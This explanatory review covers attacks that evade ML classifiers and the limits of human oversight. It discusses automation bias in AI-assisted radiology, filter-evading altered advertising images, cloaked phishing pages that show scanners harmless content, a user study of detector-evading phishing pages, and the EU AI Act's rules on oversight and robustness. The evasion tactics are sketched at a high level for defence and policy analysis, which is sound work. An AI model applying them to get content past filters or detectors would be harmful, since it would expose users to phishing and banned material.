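Many attackers want the machine to find nothing, for example when they try to get a banned picture past a filter. Yan Chen and colleagues tested how well people read mammograms when an AI system misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers assessed 60 mammograms, first unaided and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On the cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

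Eye tracking showed that readers paused slightly less often on those images (0.44 times per second, down from 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56). These changes seem too small to explain the whole drop, so readers may also have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

Readers coped better with the tool's false alarms. On cancer-free mammograms that it had wrongly marked, they correctly gave a clean result 39% of the time, up from 21% without help. In one case, the tool gave its marks low suspicion scores, and the number of readers who wrongly suspected cancer fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, an attacker who can't make the tool miss something entirely might still gain by lowering its suspicion score.

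Experience protected readers more in a study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group gave only 30 readings per condition, so the study could easily have missed small differences, but the result fits the mammogram studies in which experienced readers were less easily swayed.

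### What attackers do in practice

Most of the attacks that researchers have found outside the laboratory are simple. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), written by academics and industry practitioners, examines several systems, including Facebook's spam detector. The detector has four layers, and the upper ones can block most attacks without necessarily using machine learning. An attacker who fools one model may therefore still not get past the whole system.

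They also examined a commercial phishing detector that compares how web pages look. Most of its failures came from ordinary changes that its developers had not anticipated, and they found no evidence that anyone had used gradients to fool it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors. Real attackers can't see these systems' gradients, and the paper describes simple changes that require no knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks.

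This evidence is incomplete because investigators are unlikely to find an attack that neither the machine nor any person detected. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for better forensic methods. The 2026 paper cites their finding but does not report a new search.

Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched a much larger set of about 4 million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. They found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements that advertisers had altered to get past filters by adding noise or texture, blurring the pictures or turning them grey. The distortions were clearly visible, but people could still see what the pictures showed and read the contact details. Four widely used filters all failed to detect 35.6% of the advertisements.

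A moderator who saw one of these pictures would usually recognise it easily, whatever she thought of the noise. The difficulty is getting these pictures, roughly one in 1,000, in front of her. One of them showed different content on a white background than on a black one and looked different in Firefox and Chrome, so a moderator might not have seen the picture that other users saw.

Boulila and colleagues describe phishing pages that show harmless content to automatic scanners and a fake login form to everyone else. Some attackers activate the page only after the email has passed the filter, and others put the link in a QR code so that the victim opens it on a less protected phone. Unlike hidden text, these attacks are visible to the person but not to the machine. Employees may therefore catch things that no scanner can, but only if they recognise the fake page.

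Nobody has measured what share of real attacks involve changes a person would notice. In most known cases, the attacker makes visible changes or doesn't alter the content at all. However, Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched for explicit pictures that people could still recognise, and the email study includes only messages that employees had reported, so both methods over-represent attacks that people can see.

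### Phishing pages that got past a detector

An attacker who visibly changes a phishing page risks alerting the victim. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 470 people, who each judged screenshots of 15 pages. Half saw genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw genuine pages and phishing pages that had fooled a detector, some made by the researchers and some by criminals. Everyone knew the study was about phishing.

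| Page | Share of answers that called it phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing page | 51% |
| Researchers' page with added typing errors | 85% |
| Researchers' pages with extra images, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| Criminals' page that had fooled a commercial detector | 63% |
| Genuine page | 12–14% |

Typing errors made people much more suspicious. The other three changes made no detectable difference, even though a new background alters far more of the page than a few misspelled words do. An attacker can therefore fool the detector with some visible changes and still deceive people about as often as before.

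People also rarely mentioned these changes when they explained their answers. Only 3 of the 89 comments the researchers analysed for pages with a new background came from people who recognised the page as phishing and mentioned the background. Other people recognised the page as phishing for unrelated reasons, such as too many logos.

People were suspicious of the criminals' pages more often than of ordinary phishing pages, but the reason is unclear. The criminals' pages imitated only eight of the 15 brands, and many may have been badly made to begin with. People who said they often visited a brand's website were slightly worse at judging its pages, perhaps from overconfidence.

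These results probably overstate how well people do when nobody has warned them. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people 18 phishing pages from Sigma's queue and two genuine pages, in a survey that didn't mention phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each screenshot showed a page from a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5.

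Some people may have agreed because they recognised the brand, without believing that the page was genuine, so the ratings are only a rough measure of deception. The researchers called most of the hundreds of pages Sigma gave them "poorly crafted" and deliberately included some convincing ones. The average therefore doesn't show how often a typical page would fool someone, but it does show that some real pages can get past an automatic detector and then convince most people who see them. The most convincing pages came first, and agreement dropped near the end, when the fakes were cruder and participants had perhaps grown suspicious.

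This collection includes only pages that Sigma's security staff confirmed as phishing, so it can't show how many they missed. People whose job is to check suspicious pages also have more reason to be suspicious than a customer who only wants to log in.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has separate rules for human oversight and for technical resistance to attacks. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and migration, and those built into certain regulated products. An ordinary spam filter generally falls outside these rules.

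Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from a distance, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. This is close to asking for an independent label, though two people can still make the same mistake if they look at the same altered picture.

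Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises it as requiring measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for technical solutions that include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. It sets no minimum robust accuracy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the Commission must instead encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness.

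The Act's introductory Recital 66 lists human oversight and technical resistance as separate requirements, and Article 15 requires technical solutions. A company could use human review as part of its response to attacks, but review alone would not satisfy Article 15. The words "where appropriate" still leave room to argue about which technical measures a particular system needs.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because an amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. The later date will generally cover AI in medical devices, including tools that help radiologists read scans.
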